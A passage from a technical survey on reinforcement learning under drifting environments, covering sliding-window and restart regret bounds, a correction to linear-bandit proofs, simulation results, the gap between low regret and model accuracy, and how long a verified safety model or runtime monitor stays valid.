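| 100 episodes | 1,000 | 16,000 | 17,000 |
| all 10,000 episodes | 100 | 16,000,000 | 16,000,100 |

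The best memory length, 25 episodes in this example, depends on P. Iten and colleagues also give a choice that doesn't, with W proportional to N^(1/2), which is 100 episodes here. The regret bound is then of order (1 + P)·N^(3/4). For a fixed budget, this still grows more slowly than N, but it increases linearly with P instead of as P^(1/4). In this example, the bound gives no useful limit on regret.

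If the learner keeps all its measurements, the drift term is N^(3/2)·P. This grows faster than N for any fixed P above zero, so the bound no longer guarantees sublinear regret. The learner itself can also fail. Suppose the motor's speed drops from 1 to 0.5 halfway through the run and stays there. At the end, half the measurements come from before the drop, so the model predicts 0.75, an error of 0.25. The error was even larger in all earlier episodes after the drop. A longer run doesn't help, because the number of old measurements grows with it. If an error of 0.25 leads to a worse policy, regret grows in proportion to N.

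Leaving out γ makes the rate look better than it is for systems with many variables. For the common squared exponential kernel, γ grows as the logarithm of the number of observations raised to a power one greater than the number of state and action variables. With 20 variables and a million observations, the formula gives about 10²⁴, far more information than a million noisy observations could yield. The rate therefore describes only extremely long runs of such systems. With a linear kernel, the figure is only about 280.

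### The correction in linear models

The exponent 3/4 comes from the factor √W in the drift term, which early analyses of linear bandits left out by mistake.

In a linear bandit, the mean reward of an option with features x is x·θ, where the vector θ drifts and the learner estimates it by least squares. Suppose θ changes by a vector u after step p. This change contributes Mu to the estimate's error, where M = V⁻¹A. A is the sum of x·xᵀ over the remembered data up to step p, and V is the same sum over all remembered data, plus a small constant matrix. With a single feature, M is roughly the share of the data from before the change, which cannot exceed 1. The early proofs included the claim that M likewise never makes a vector longer when there are several features.

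The eigenvalues of M lie between 0 and 1, but M need not be symmetric, and an asymmetric matrix can greatly lengthen a vector even when none of its eigenvalues exceeds 1. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, use the matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 1) to show why the argument fails. Both its eigenvalues are 1, but it turns (0, 1) into (−10, 1), which is about ten times as long.

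They also prove that no better argument can rescue the claim. They construct a sequence of two-dimensional features for which M lengthens some vector by a factor of at least 0.056·√W. The computed factor is 5.9 for 3,000 observations and 18.5 for 30,000. With d features, the corrected proof has an extra factor of √(dW) in the drift term, and the regret over T steps becomes

d^(7/8)·V^(1/4)·T^(3/4),

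where V now stands for the total movement of θ. Touati and Vincent, who made the same correction independently, credit Peng Zhao with noticing the gap first.

The impossibility result concerns one step of the proof, so the algorithms may do better than the corrected bound. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the limitation comes from the analysis or the algorithm. In their simulations with two features and 50,000 steps, they used a memory ten times as long as the order of the corrected bound suggests. Under gradual drift, this meant about 1,500 steps instead of 150. The results fit the earlier point that discounting suits gradual drift and restarts suit abrupt changes.

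Wei and Luo recovered the better rate, V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), for linear bandits and linear MDPs with MASTER. The base learner's guarantee has to hold only while total drift is at most about 1/√t after t steps. If θ has moved by at most v in t steps, the drift changes the prediction for any option by at most v·√t times the prediction's sampling uncertainty. When v is below 1/√t, this change is no larger than the sampling uncertainty, so a slightly larger exploration bonus covers it. MASTER restarts when its tests detect too much change, whereas a fixed restart schedule can't ensure that drift stays this small in every block.

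MASTER's test thresholds make it impractical, and this recovery also requires the set of available options in a linear bandit to stay fixed, according to *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*. The paper's discounting method has a simpler proof and improves the factor d^(7/8) to d^(3/4), but the exponent of T remains 3/4. The exponent is also 3/4 for the paper's model-based learner in linear mixture MDPs, where the transition probabilities are linear in a vector of unknown parameters.

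### SW-OPEA and general function classes

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of linearity. Its model-free algorithm for episodic tasks, SW-OPEA, starts with a class of candidate value functions, each of which assigns a value to every action in every state.

For each candidate, the learner looks at the transitions of the last W episodes. It compares the value of the action taken with the reward plus the candidate's value for the next state, and adds up the squared differences. It keeps a candidate if this sum exceeds the smallest achievable one by no more than

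β + 2H²·(local variation budget).

The local variation budget is the sum, over all episodes in the window, of the distance between each episode's transition probabilities and the current ones. With this allowance, the current optimal value function stays among the candidates with high probability. The learner then follows the most optimistic remaining candidate. It sees the whole reward function after each episode, so it can apply the latest rewards to all the old transitions, and only the transition data become outdated.

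Suppose the transition probabilities change by v per episode. Data from j episodes ago are off by up to j·v, and the local budget is of order v·W². In the regret bound, this adds a loss of order √(v·W) per episode, while sampling error adds 1/√W. The best window is 1/√v episodes, which gives a loss of order v^(1/4) per episode. For v = 0.0001, the window is 100 episodes. Over N episodes of steady drift, V is v·N, and the regret is again of order V^(1/4)·N^(3/4). In this bound, a measure of the candidate class's complexity replaces the number of states. For linear MDPs, this measure grows in proportion to the number of features, up to logarithmic factors.

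Feng and colleagues define v as the largest average change per episode over any stretch of episodes, and a stretch can be as short as a single change. One large jump therefore makes v large for the whole run, so the bound suits gradual drift much better than rare, abrupt changes. The learner also needs to know the local budget for every window, a requirement Cheung and colleagues criticised in Variation-aware UCRL. Feng and colleagues suggest using a bandit algorithm to tune the window by trial instead, but leave the analysis of this version to future work.

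### From Gaussian processes to neural ensembles

The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data makes fitting take eight times as long. For larger systems, Iten and colleagues use an ensemble of five neural networks and treat the disagreement among their predictions as the uncertainty. The regret theorem does not cover this version, which differs in several ways from the version in the proof.

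| Component | Regret theorem | Neural network simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gaussian process with a suitable kernel | five neural networks |
| Uncertainty | posterior standard deviation with a proven error bound | disagreement among the networks |
| Weight λ of the bonus | given by a formula | tuned automatically |
| Memory length W | one value that the bound holds for | tuned for each system |
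| Planning | finds the best policy exactly | trains a policy network |
| Forgetting | removes old data | removes old data and adds soft resets |

The networks can agree on a wrong prediction, and no result bounds their error by a multiple of their disagreement. Emptying the buffer also doesn't erase what the networks have learned from the old data, because their parameters carry over. Soft resets weaken the old data's influence. At set intervals, the learner sets each parameter of the model and the policy to 80 percent of its old value plus 20 percent of a new random value. In tests of different percentages, stronger resets clearly reduced performance, mainly by damaging the policy.

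### Experiments with weakening actuators

The baseline in all experiments is SOMBRL, which uses the same optimistic planning but keeps all its data. One simulation uses Gaussian processes, as in the theorem. The learner has to control a pendulum, and the maximum torque halves at episode 10. On average over five random seeds, R-OMBRL and SW-OMBRL adapted to the weaker motor, while the regret of SOMBRL kept growing linearly.

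The experiments with neural ensembles use the pendulum and two simulated running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. The limit on their actuators' strength decays exponentially towards a lower level.

| System | Final limit, share of original | Decay rates per episode | Memory W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20% | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 20 episodes |
| HalfCheetah | 20% | 0.002, 0.005, 0.007 | 200 episodes |
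| Hopper | 30% | 0.002, 0.005, 0.007 | 200 episodes |

To estimate the dynamic regret, Iten and colleagues trained a separate learner to convergence at several fixed actuator strengths and used its performance as the benchmark. Averaged over five seeds, both forgetting methods had much lower regret than SOMBRL at all decay rates. On five more simulated systems, the methods performed about equally while the actuators kept their full strength, but SOMBRL again fell behind once the actuators began to weaken. One of these systems, a humanoid robot, barely tests drift if its listed decay rate of 0.000003 is per episode, because its actuator limit would fall by only 0.2 percentage points in 1,000 episodes.

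The simulations test recovery from a long decline better than they test tracking of endless drift. At the fastest rates, 86 percent of the pendulum's decline and 75 percent of the running robots' decline happen within one memory length. The buffer then mixes data from very different conditions, so much of the benefit probably comes later, when the limit levels off and the buffer fills with data from a nearly constant system. The total change also stays bounded however long the run lasts. Iten and colleagues say that abrupt and cyclic changes still need to be tested.

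The comparison also favours the forgetting methods in two ways. SOMBRL has no forgetting mechanism, so the results don't separate the effect of limiting the buffer from that of the soft resets. The memory lengths were tuning parameters, ranging from 20 to 1,200 episodes across the eight systems, and a learner facing unknown drift would have to choose one in advance.

An experiment with a radio-controlled car isolates the effect of the buffer, because R-OMBRL and SOMBRL differed only in the buffer and neither used soft resets. The car had to turn and park at a target, which is best done at full throttle by sliding into place. After episode 14, the throttle limit fell to 25 percent of its original value over three episodes, so the car had to learn to park without sliding. After 30 episodes, R-OMBRL parked successfully, but SOMBRL, with nearly half its data from before the change, did not. R-OMBRL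 also earned higher returns after the change, averaged over six seeds.

However, the timing of the reset was almost ideal. R-OMBRL emptied its buffer every 15 episodes, so it discarded the old data at episode 15, just as the throttle began to weaken. If the change had come at episode 20, the model would have kept some full-throttle data until the next reset at episode 30.

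## What low regret says about the accuracy of the model

The bounds and most of the experiments so far measure lost reward. Someone who wants to use the learned model for another purpose, such as checking whether a plan is safe, needs to know how accurate the model is. The regret proofs show that an accurate model leads to low regret, but they don't show that an agent with low regret has an accurate model.

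For SWUCRL2-CW, the connection is Proposition 2 of Cheung and colleagues. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, and its widened confidence set contains a model with a diameter of at most D. The loss at that step is then at most

2·v_r + 4D·(v_p + η) + 2·(reward radius at (s,a)) + 4D·(transition radius at (s,a)),

apart from a small planning error and a term that largely cancels over many steps. Here v_r and v_p are the changes in rewards and transitions since the window began. Lemma 5 of Ortner and colleagues has a similar form. It adds up the differences between model and world over the states that the learner visits, and multiplies the differences in transitions by at most D.

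A model that is accurate at the visited pairs therefore keeps regret low, but low regret does not prove that the model is accurate. Even at a visited pair, the robot may estimate the tunnel's success rate as 0.7 instead of 0.8 and lose nothing, because it still chooses the tunnel over a bridge with a rate of 0.5. Larger errors can remain in places the learner avoids, during short periods, and about harms that the reward omits. The papers on drift do not discuss these gaps, so the arguments below are inferred from their theorems unless a sentence names a source.

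### Places the learner avoids

Suppose the robot has settled on the tunnel, which has a success rate of 0.8, and the bridge then collapses, so that its success rate falls from 0.5 to 0. The robot loses no reward, because the best policy is still to use the tunnel. But its model still gives the bridge a rate of 0.5, an L1 error of 1 that lasts as long as the robot stays away from the bridge. If the tunnel later floods, the best policy under the model is to use the bridge, with a predicted 0.333 parcels per step, when the true figure is zero.

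The robot could keep its model of the bridge current by going there regularly, but this would lower its reward. Ortner and colleagues note that sampling a particular state-action pair usually means losing some reward, because the learner first has to travel to the state. A learner that minimises regret therefore makes such trips only where they might reveal a better policy. The bound for continuous systems in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* likewise sums the model's uncertainty only along the trajectory that a policy produces.

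### When competence does require an accurate model

Several recent theorems seem to contradict this, because they derive an accurate model from low regret. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on a rich enough set of multi-step goals, one can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

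The method amounts to offering the agent bets. In the version in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), the agent's first action commits it to either at most k successes in n attempts or more than k. Given 100 attempts at a tunnel it can get through 80 percent of the time, a competent robot bets on "more than k" up to k = 79 and on "at most k" from k = 80. The value of k at which it switches reveals its estimate of the success rate.

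Richens and colleagues consider agents whose chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For a transition with probability P, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the tunnel, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the model's error is 0.06. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, such as a rare accident, the limit is 0.0047, almost five times the probability, so an agent can meet the condition without knowing that the accident is possible. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn such low-probability transitions. They also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not have any model of the transitions.

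These theorems don't apply to the parcel robot, which has low regret for a single reward function and is never asked to bet on the bridge. Nayebi states explicitly that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. His result needs only low average regret, but the bound it gives is on the average error. A world with 10 states and 2 actions has 200 combinations of state, action and next state. An average error of 0.01 over these allows a total error of 2, which is enough for the model to be completely wrong about one state-action pair.

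The theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Nayebi also assume fixed transition probabilities, which a drifting environment does not have. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers changed environments and finds that, when regret is small, the error of the recovered causal model grows in proportion to the regret. But *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that this line of work gives the agent the task or the environment as an input, whereas a learner under drift must detect environmental changes on its own.

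Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, give up on accuracy everywhere. They observe that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of dynamics that don't matter for their tasks, and they certify one transition at a time. If an agent passes the tests for a transition, the error of its implied estimate is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ·P(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For the tunnel, with the same n and δ, this is 0.026. They prove that any model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must differ substantially from the world outside the certified transitions. Their algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether it lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. The certificate therefore cannot replace measurement, and somebody has to measure the transition again after a change.

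### Short periods of large error

A regret bound limits total regret over T steps. The rough rate V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is 21,500 for V = 10 and a million steps. If the tunnel closes completely while the bridge still works half the time, a robot that keeps trying the tunnel loses 0.333 per step. It could do this for about 64,000 steps in a row before its loss reached 21,500, and its model would predict a success rate of 0.8 for the closed tunnel the whole time. Averaged over the full run, the loss would be only about 0.02 per step.

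The proof for SWUCRL2-CW allows for periods when the confidence sets may not contain the true MDP, and it assumes maximum regret on every step in them. For V_p = 10, a window of 316 steps and a margin of 0.056, these periods can cover about 112,000 of a million steps. When the environment doesn't change, UCRL2's confidence sets contain the true MDP at all times with high probability.

A short memory also limits accuracy when nothing goes wrong. The two-route world has four state-action pairs, so if the robot divided a window of 2,154 steps evenly among them, each would get about 538 attempts. With that many attempts, the confidence radius of Cheung and colleagues would determine each success rate only to within 0.37. A radius of 0.05 would require about 29,000 attempts per pair, many times more than the window holds. These constants are conservative, but a window that is good for regret may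 still be much too short for a precise model.

### Harms that the reward omits

Suppose one in 100 tunnel attempts injures a maintenance worker, and the robot then returns to the depot as it does after any other failure. The model has only two states, so it can be exactly right about every transition and reward without representing the injuries. The robot has zero regret even though it injures about 5,600 workers in a million steps.

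One could add a second depot state that means "a worker was just injured". If the robot's future rewards are the same from both depot states, an error about how often it reaches each one adds no regret. The factor D in the proofs is an upper limit on the difference in value between states, and here that difference is zero. A learner that counts transitions would still record the injuries. RestartQ-UCB, which stores only values, would give both states the same value and keep no record of how often the injuries occur.

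Including the injury in the reward makes regret sensitive to it, but the guarantee is weak. Suppose the designer treats an injury as being as bad as losing 100 parcels. Since the theorems require rewards between 0 and 1, an injury then lowers the reward by about 1 and a lost parcel by only about 0.01. A total regret of 21,500 could still include more than 21,000 injuries.

The theorem of Cheung and colleagues also does not cover permanent harm, because it requires a finite diameter at every step. If a state represents a worker's death, the learner can never get from it to a state in which the worker is alive, so the diameter is infinite. Removing that state makes the theorem apply again, but the model then no longer represents the death.

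### Changes for the worse and for the better

How a learner finds out about a change depends on whether it uses the place that has changed.

| Change | Does the learner notice? | Regret until it notices |
|---|---|---|
| The route in use gets worse | yes, by using it | grows if another route is now better |
| The route in use gets better | yes, by using it | none |
| An unused route gets worse | not without a new trial | none |
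| An unused route becomes the best | not without a new trial | grows |

The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* demonstrates the difference with two mazes. In the first, the short path to the goal closes after 1,000 steps and a longer one opens. All three learners earned no reward for a while, then found the new path. In the second, a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps and the old path stays open. Two of the three learners did not find the shortcut in the next 3,000 steps. Their models contained no shortcut, so more planning made them less likely to go where it was.

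The third learner, Dyna-Q+, did find it. It adds a bonus for trying a state-action pair, and the bonus grows with the time since the last trial. Forgetting and random probing have a similar effect. But none of these methods can determine whether an unused route has become better or worse before the robot tries it. If the robot returns to a bridge to see whether workers have repaired it, the bridge may have collapsed, and the robot then corrects its model only by having an accident. The same is true when the route in use becomes dangerous.

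### How a window restores optimism about a hazard

Suppose the two-route world stops switching. The tunnel stays open and lets the robot through with probability 0.8, while the bridge stays closed. A robot that tries the bridge falls into the river and drifts back to the bank it came from. The learner uses a window of 40,000 steps to allow for further changes.

When the robot uses the tunnel, its window holds about 20,000 tunnel attempts from each bank. Cheung and colleagues' radius then gives a highest plausible crossing rate of 0.86 for the tunnel. The rate for the bridge depends on how many falls are still in the window. These figures omit the margin η because it adds the same amount to both routes.

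| Falls from one bank still in the window | Highest plausible crossing rate, bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.27 | tunnel |
| 400 | 0.43 | tunnel |
| 200 | 0.60 | tunnel |
| 100 | 0.85 | tunnel |
| 50 | 1 | bridge |
| 0 | 1 | bridge |

The bridge hasn't changed, and the robot has observed the same thing there every time. The planner chooses the bridge again only because the earlier falls are no longer in the window, and the robot falls into the river again.

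To keep choosing the tunnel, the planner needs about 98 falls from each bank in its window. A million steps contain 25 such windows, so the robot falls about 4,900 times in all, ignoring the extra falls that long planning phases cause. If the planner kept all its data, about 220 falls would be enough for the whole run.

### How often old errors recur

A learner with a shorter memory faces the same hazards again more often. With the memory of 2,154 steps from the section on forgetting, a learner restarts about 464 times in a million steps. Each restart resets all state-action counts to zero, so the learner again treats every transition as possible, including a safe crossing by the bridge.

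When a pair is reopened, the robot may repeat an old error, depending on the planner. In a block of 2,154 steps, the tunnel's highest plausible rate stays at 1 almost throughout. The bridge's also stays at 1 until the robot has fallen about 73 times from the same bank, so until then the two routes look equally good. If the planner breaks the tie in favour of the tunnel, the robot stays dry. If it favours the bridge, the robot falls at least 73 times from each bank in every block, or about 68,000 times in the whole run. In the regret proofs, each fall counts only as a lost step.

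The number of restarts is T/W, which equals V^(2/3)·T^(1/3). If the total change V stays the same, a run eight times as long has twice as many restarts. If the world keeps drifting at the same speed, V grows in proportion to T, and old errors recur at a constant rate for as long as the learner runs. A learner that restarts therefore loses the guarantee UCRL2 has in a fixed world, that each error causes loss only a limited number of times.

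Zhang's results on bandits already showed that a learner that rarely retries bad options is slow to notice when one improves. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that an algorithm whose regret grows only as log T in a fixed environment must have regret of at least order T/log T in some environment with abrupt changes. Such an algorithm tries a bad arm only about log T times, so it sometimes goes about T/log T steps without trying it, and the arm can become the best one in that time. For a million steps, T/log T is about 72,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, the best order possible when the number of changes is fixed.

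The discounting algorithm that Garivier and Moulines analyse avoids these long gaps. But for a fixed discount factor, their bound on how often it plays an inferior arm grows in proportion to T, even if the reward distributions never change.

### A permanent list of known hazards

To avoid repeating accidents, the learner could keep a separate list of dangerous state-action pairs when it discards its estimates at each restart, and the planner would never choose a pair on the list. None of the papers discussed here analyses such a list, so what follows is again derived from their results.

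The list works well for the closed bridge. If the robot adds the bridge to the list after 73 falls from each bank, it falls 146 times in the whole run instead of up to 68,000. It also loses no reward by obeying the list, as long as the bridge stays closed and the tunnel stays open.

The list keeps the learner away from a hazard even after the hazard ends. In the original robot example, the tunnel works 80 percent of the time and the bridge is on the list. If workers repair the bridge so that it works 95 percent of the time, the robot loses 0.043 parcels per step by avoiding it, or about 43,000 in a million steps. This loss grows in proportion to time, so a learner with a permanent list cannot guarantee sublinear dynamic regret. The loss may be worth accepting if avoiding the bridge matters more than the parcels, but the learner no longer has the guarantee that justified the algorithm.

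In the original two-route world, the list does worse. The tunnel and the bridge take turns being open, and within 400 steps the robot has failed about 100 times on each route from each bank. A list based on these failures would contain all four state-action pairs, so the robot could never cross again, although one route is always open. The list would increase the world's diameter from 1 to infinity.

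The amount of evidence required for an entry also matters. If one failure is enough, the robot will list the good tunnel, which fails 20 percent of the time, after five attempts on average. If an entry requires many failures, the robot has to fail that many times first. For an accident with a probability of 0.001 per attempt, the robot needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. The list can contain only accidents that the learner can observe, so it would not help the injured workers in the two-state model.

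Finally, the list covers only the places where accidents have already happened. If the hazard moves from the bridge to the tunnel, the list steers the robot towards it. In a continuous system, the designer must also decide how far around each accident the ban extends.

A compromise is to let entries expire. With a lifetime of 100,000 steps, the bridge would reopen about ten times in a million steps instead of 464, but the robot could miss a repair for up to 100,000 steps. A suitable lifetime depends on how quickly the hazard can change, which the learner cannot tell from its own data while it stays away from the bridge.

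## How long a verified model stays valid and how to renew it

Low regret does not show that a model is accurate, so a safety argument has to establish accuracy directly. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches to AI safety, does this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

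A model is verified if someone has shown, at a given date, that it lies within a stated error of the real system. In a drifting environment, the model's error grows after that date, so the proof protects people only while the model still matches the system.

### How accurate the model has to be

Suppose a proof shows that in the model, the probability of an accident during a task of H steps is at most q. Let e be the largest L1 distance between the model's transition probabilities and the true ones at any state-action pair. The true accident probability is then at most

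q + H·e/2.

An L1 error of e in the model's transition probabilities changes the outcome of each step with probability at most e/2, and these probabilities add up over the task. With e = 0.1, the error can raise the risk over a ten-step task by as much as 0.5, which makes most proofs useless. To keep the increase to at most 0.01 over 100 steps, e must be no more than 0.0002.

This is the worst case. Verification of a particular system may tolerate larger errors, because errors in some places do not raise the risk. In either case, the proof applies only while the model's error is at most the proof's tolerance, e.

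### The validity period

If the initial error is e₀ and no transition distribution moves by more than v per step, the error after t steps is at most e₀ + v·t. The proof therefore remains valid for

(e − e₀)/v steps.

As the robot's tunnel silted up, its success rate fell by two millionths per attempt, which is an L1 change of four millionths. With an initial error of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, a model of this tunnel stays valid for 12,500 steps.

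The measures of change used for regret do not determine how long a verified model stays valid, because that requires a limit on the speed of change. A variation budget of 0.8 covers the tunnel's whole decline over 200,000 attempts, but it also allows a single jump of 0.8 one step after verification. A limit on the number of changes likewise allows a jump right after verification.

### The fastest drift that renewal can follow

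To renew the model, someone has to measure the transition probabilities again, and the world keeps moving during the measurement. Suppose there are m state-action pairs and the learner samples each of them n times, one sample per step. The sampling error is about c/√n, where c depends on the noise and the required confidence. The whole round takes m·n steps, so the oldest data may be off by v·m·n when it ends. Together,

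error ≤ c/√n + v·m·n.

More samples reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest at n = (c/(2vm))^(2/3), where it equals 1.5·(2c²·m·v)^(1/3). Setting this equal to e gives the fastest drift at which the round can still guarantee the tolerance:

v = 4e³/(27·c²·m).

A world with 10 states and 2 actions has m = 20. Setting c = 2 gives about 95 percent confidence for a single state-action pair with two equally likely next states. With this c and a tolerance of 0.1, the fastest permitted drift is about 1.9 millionths per step. The next table shows the error at exactly this rate.

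| Samples per pair | Steps for the round | Sampling error | Drift during the round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.200 | 0.004 | 0.204 |
| 900 | 18,000 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.028 | 0.185 | 0.213 |

Even with the best choice of 900 samples per pair, the error reaches the tolerance just as the round ends, so the new model's validity period is zero. If the drift is 0.5 millionths per step, the same round ends with an error of 0.076, and the model stays valid for about 48,700 steps. The next round takes 18,000 of those steps, which leaves about 30,700 for other work.

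The limit depends strongly on the set-up, as the following table shows. Each row changes one feature of the example.

| Set-up | Fastest permitted drift, in millionths per step |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.9 |
| Tolerance of 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 95 percent confidence for all 20 pairs at once (c ≈ 3) | 0.8 |
| Ten steps needed to reach each pair | 0.19 |
| Old model must stay valid until the next round ends | 0.9 |
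| Pairs sampled in rotation | 3.7 |
| Proof depends on only 5 of the 20 pairs | 7.4 |
| Ten robots share the sampling | 19 |

Halving the tolerance cuts the permitted drift rate to an eighth. For the tolerance of 0.0002 from the 100-step task, the limit falls to about 1.5·10⁻¹⁴ per step, so the world would have to be practically fixed. Rare events vary less from sample to sample, which lowers c. For an event with a probability of 0.001, c is about 0.12 and the limit rises to about 4·10⁻¹² per step.

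The formula assumes that the learner can sample every pair at will, but most learners have to travel to a pair first, and some pairs are dangerous to sample. If one tunnel attempt in 100 injures a worker, the 900 attempts in each round injure about nine people. The formula also treats all data as if they were as old as the oldest. This is nearly correct for the first pair if the learner finishes one pair before starting the next. If it samples the pairs in rotation, the data are on average only half as old, which doubles the limit.

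These calculations follow from the definitions, not from a published theorem, and they limit only what this sampling method can guarantee. A learner that knew the drift's direction could correct for the drift. But when drift is unpredictable, the lower bound on regret contains the same cube root of v, so a much better general method seems unlikely.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A system can compare each observation with the model's predictions instead of measuring everything again. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for doing this with hybrid systems, which are models that combine a controller's discrete decisions with differential equations for the physical process. An offline proof shows that every run of the model is safe. ModelPlex then derives a run-time monitor from the model, together with a proof that the monitor checks the right conditions.

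In one example, a water tank's controller may choose any inflow that cannot overfill the tank before the controller's next turn. If the tank holds 8 of 10 litres and the controller acts at least every four seconds, the highest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second. The monitor checks whether the chosen inflow was permitted and whether the new water level matches the old level plus the inflow. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that a new state inherits the safety proof if the model could have reached it from the previous state. If the check fails, a fallback controller takes over.

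The monitor's check does not depend on how the controller makes its decisions. A monitor can therefore also supervise a controller that uses machine learning, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019).

When a check fails, the proof no longer applies, but the system may still be safe. Platzer illustrates this with a bouncing ball. To keep the notation simple, the model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, and the proof shows that it never rises above its starting height. A real ball does lose speed, so it violates the monitor at the first bounce even though it stays below its starting height.

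The monitor can also detect a change too late. Suppose the valve of the water tank wears out, so that a setting of 0.5 litres per second lets in 0.6. If the tank holds 8 litres at that point, it overflows after 3.3 seconds, before the controller acts again. If the valve had worn out when the tank held only 2 litres, the level after four seconds would have been 4.4 litres instead of 4, and the fallback could have closed the valve in time.

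Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, precisely distinguish bad control decisions from mismatches between the model and the physics. The monitor can reject a bad control decision before it reaches the actuators, and they prove that a suitable fallback then keeps the system safe. For a mismatch, their theorem guarantees safety if the fallback acts from the start, but sensors can detect the mismatch only through its effects, after it has begun. Monitoring the accident itself is also insufficient. A car that must stay a foot away from other cars has to monitor its stopping distance, because a collision may be inevitable long before the gap shrinks to a foot.

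The same paper allows for inexact sensors and actuators. For the tank, the model could let the true inflow differ from the chosen inflow by up to 0.1 litres per second. With 8 litres in the tank, the controller may then choose at most 0.4 litres per second. This margin serves the same purpose as the tolerance e. If the valve starts out exact and its flow changes by at most 0.001 litres per second each day, the proof stays valid for 100 days. A larger margin keeps the proof valid for longer but restricts the controller more.

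Monitors of this kind work best when a single observation can contradict the model. The robot's tunnel model predicts success with probability 0.8, so both success and failure are consistent with it. If the true rate falls to 0.4, no single attempt contradicts the model, and the monitor never raises an alarm. Detecting this drop requires a statistical test over many attempts, such as DARLING's change detector. A monitor also checks only the transitions that occur, so it cannot detect that an unused bridge has collapsed.

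### The time needed to retrain and check again

The renewal formula includes the time for sampling but not for computing a new policy or a new proof. If this computation takes u steps, the environment can drift by up to another v·u before the new model comes into use. At a drift of one millionth per step, the environment drifts by 0.01 during a proof computation of 10,000 steps, which is a tenth of a tolerance of 0.1.

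*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) studies the corresponding problem for retraining. It points out that most theory lets the environment change from one episode to the next but treats it as fixed while the learner trains. In reality, the environment changes with wall-clock time, including during training.

Suppose a robot has to reach a moving box, and each policy update takes one second. In ten seconds, the robot can observe the box ten times and update its policy once after each observation. It then predicts the box's position well but may have a poor policy for reaching it. The robot can instead observe the box at seconds 1, 4, 7 and 10 and make three updates each time. This gives it a better policy, but one based on a less accurate prediction of the box's position.

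Lee and colleagues bound the regret by the sum of these two errors and choose the training time that minimises the bound. If the environment's variation between observations grows in proportion to the time between them, the best training time depends only logarithmically on the speed of change. For example, if each update removes a tenth of the policy's remaining error, doubling the speed of change shortens the best training time by about seven updates. The learner has to know how fast the environment changes to use the formula.

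The ProST algorithm forecasts the next model instead of treating the latest estimate as current. It was tested on three simulated robots whose desired direction of movement changed over time. Among training times of 38 to 190 gradient steps, 152 steps produced the highest reward, and both shorter and longer training reduced it. In most tests, ProST earned more reward than a similar model-based method without forecasts. On the one-legged Hopper, however, three model-free methods did better when the change was slowest.

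Only the rewards changed in these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method keeps a transition model accurate. The changes mostly followed a sine curve, which suits forecasting. Lee and colleagues leave safety constraints to future work.

Computation can become the bottleneck. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng prove that after two transition probabilities change at a single state-action pair, updating the best achievable value takes an average of nearly S·A·H operations per change in the worst case, where H is the length of an episode. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

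The proof translates a hard problem about sets into a sequence of small changes to an MDP. Some states represent sets, and the changes determine which elements of those sets lead to a reward. An algorithm that updated the value quickly would also quickly determine whether one set contains another, which the conjecture rules out.

The theorem matters for safety proofs because "reward" can stand for an accident. The best achievable value is then the highest accident probability that any controller could cause, which is needed to verify safety when the controller isn't trusted. In the proof's hard cases, the algorithm only has to distinguish a highest probability of at least 50 percent from one of at most 2 percent, so the theorem still applies when a rough answer is enough. It does not cover the easier task of checking one fixed policy.

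With a million states, 10 actions and 100 steps, an update takes about a billion operations, or roughly a second on a computer that performs a billion per second. With 10²⁰ combinations of state, action and step, it takes about 3,000 years on the same computer. Practical cases may be much easier, because the theorem is about changes chosen by an opponent. Papadimitriou and Peng also show that adding a new action takes far less computation than changing an existing one. They suggest that solving the problem again from scratch may be better than updating the old solution when an existing action changes.

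### Planning for the worst permitted change

A planner can become more cautious as its model ages, instead of trusting the model fully during a validity period and not at all afterwards. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) applies this idea to the future steps that a planner considers. The planner knows the current environment exactly and has a limit on how fast that environment can change, but it doesn't know the direction of the change.

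Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), treats planning as a game against nature.

1. It builds a tree of all sequences of actions and outcomes up to a fixed depth.
2. At each future step, nature may choose any transition probabilities that the environment could have reached by then.
3. Nature chooses the ones that are worst for the learner. To do this, it moves as much probability as the limit allows to the worst next state.
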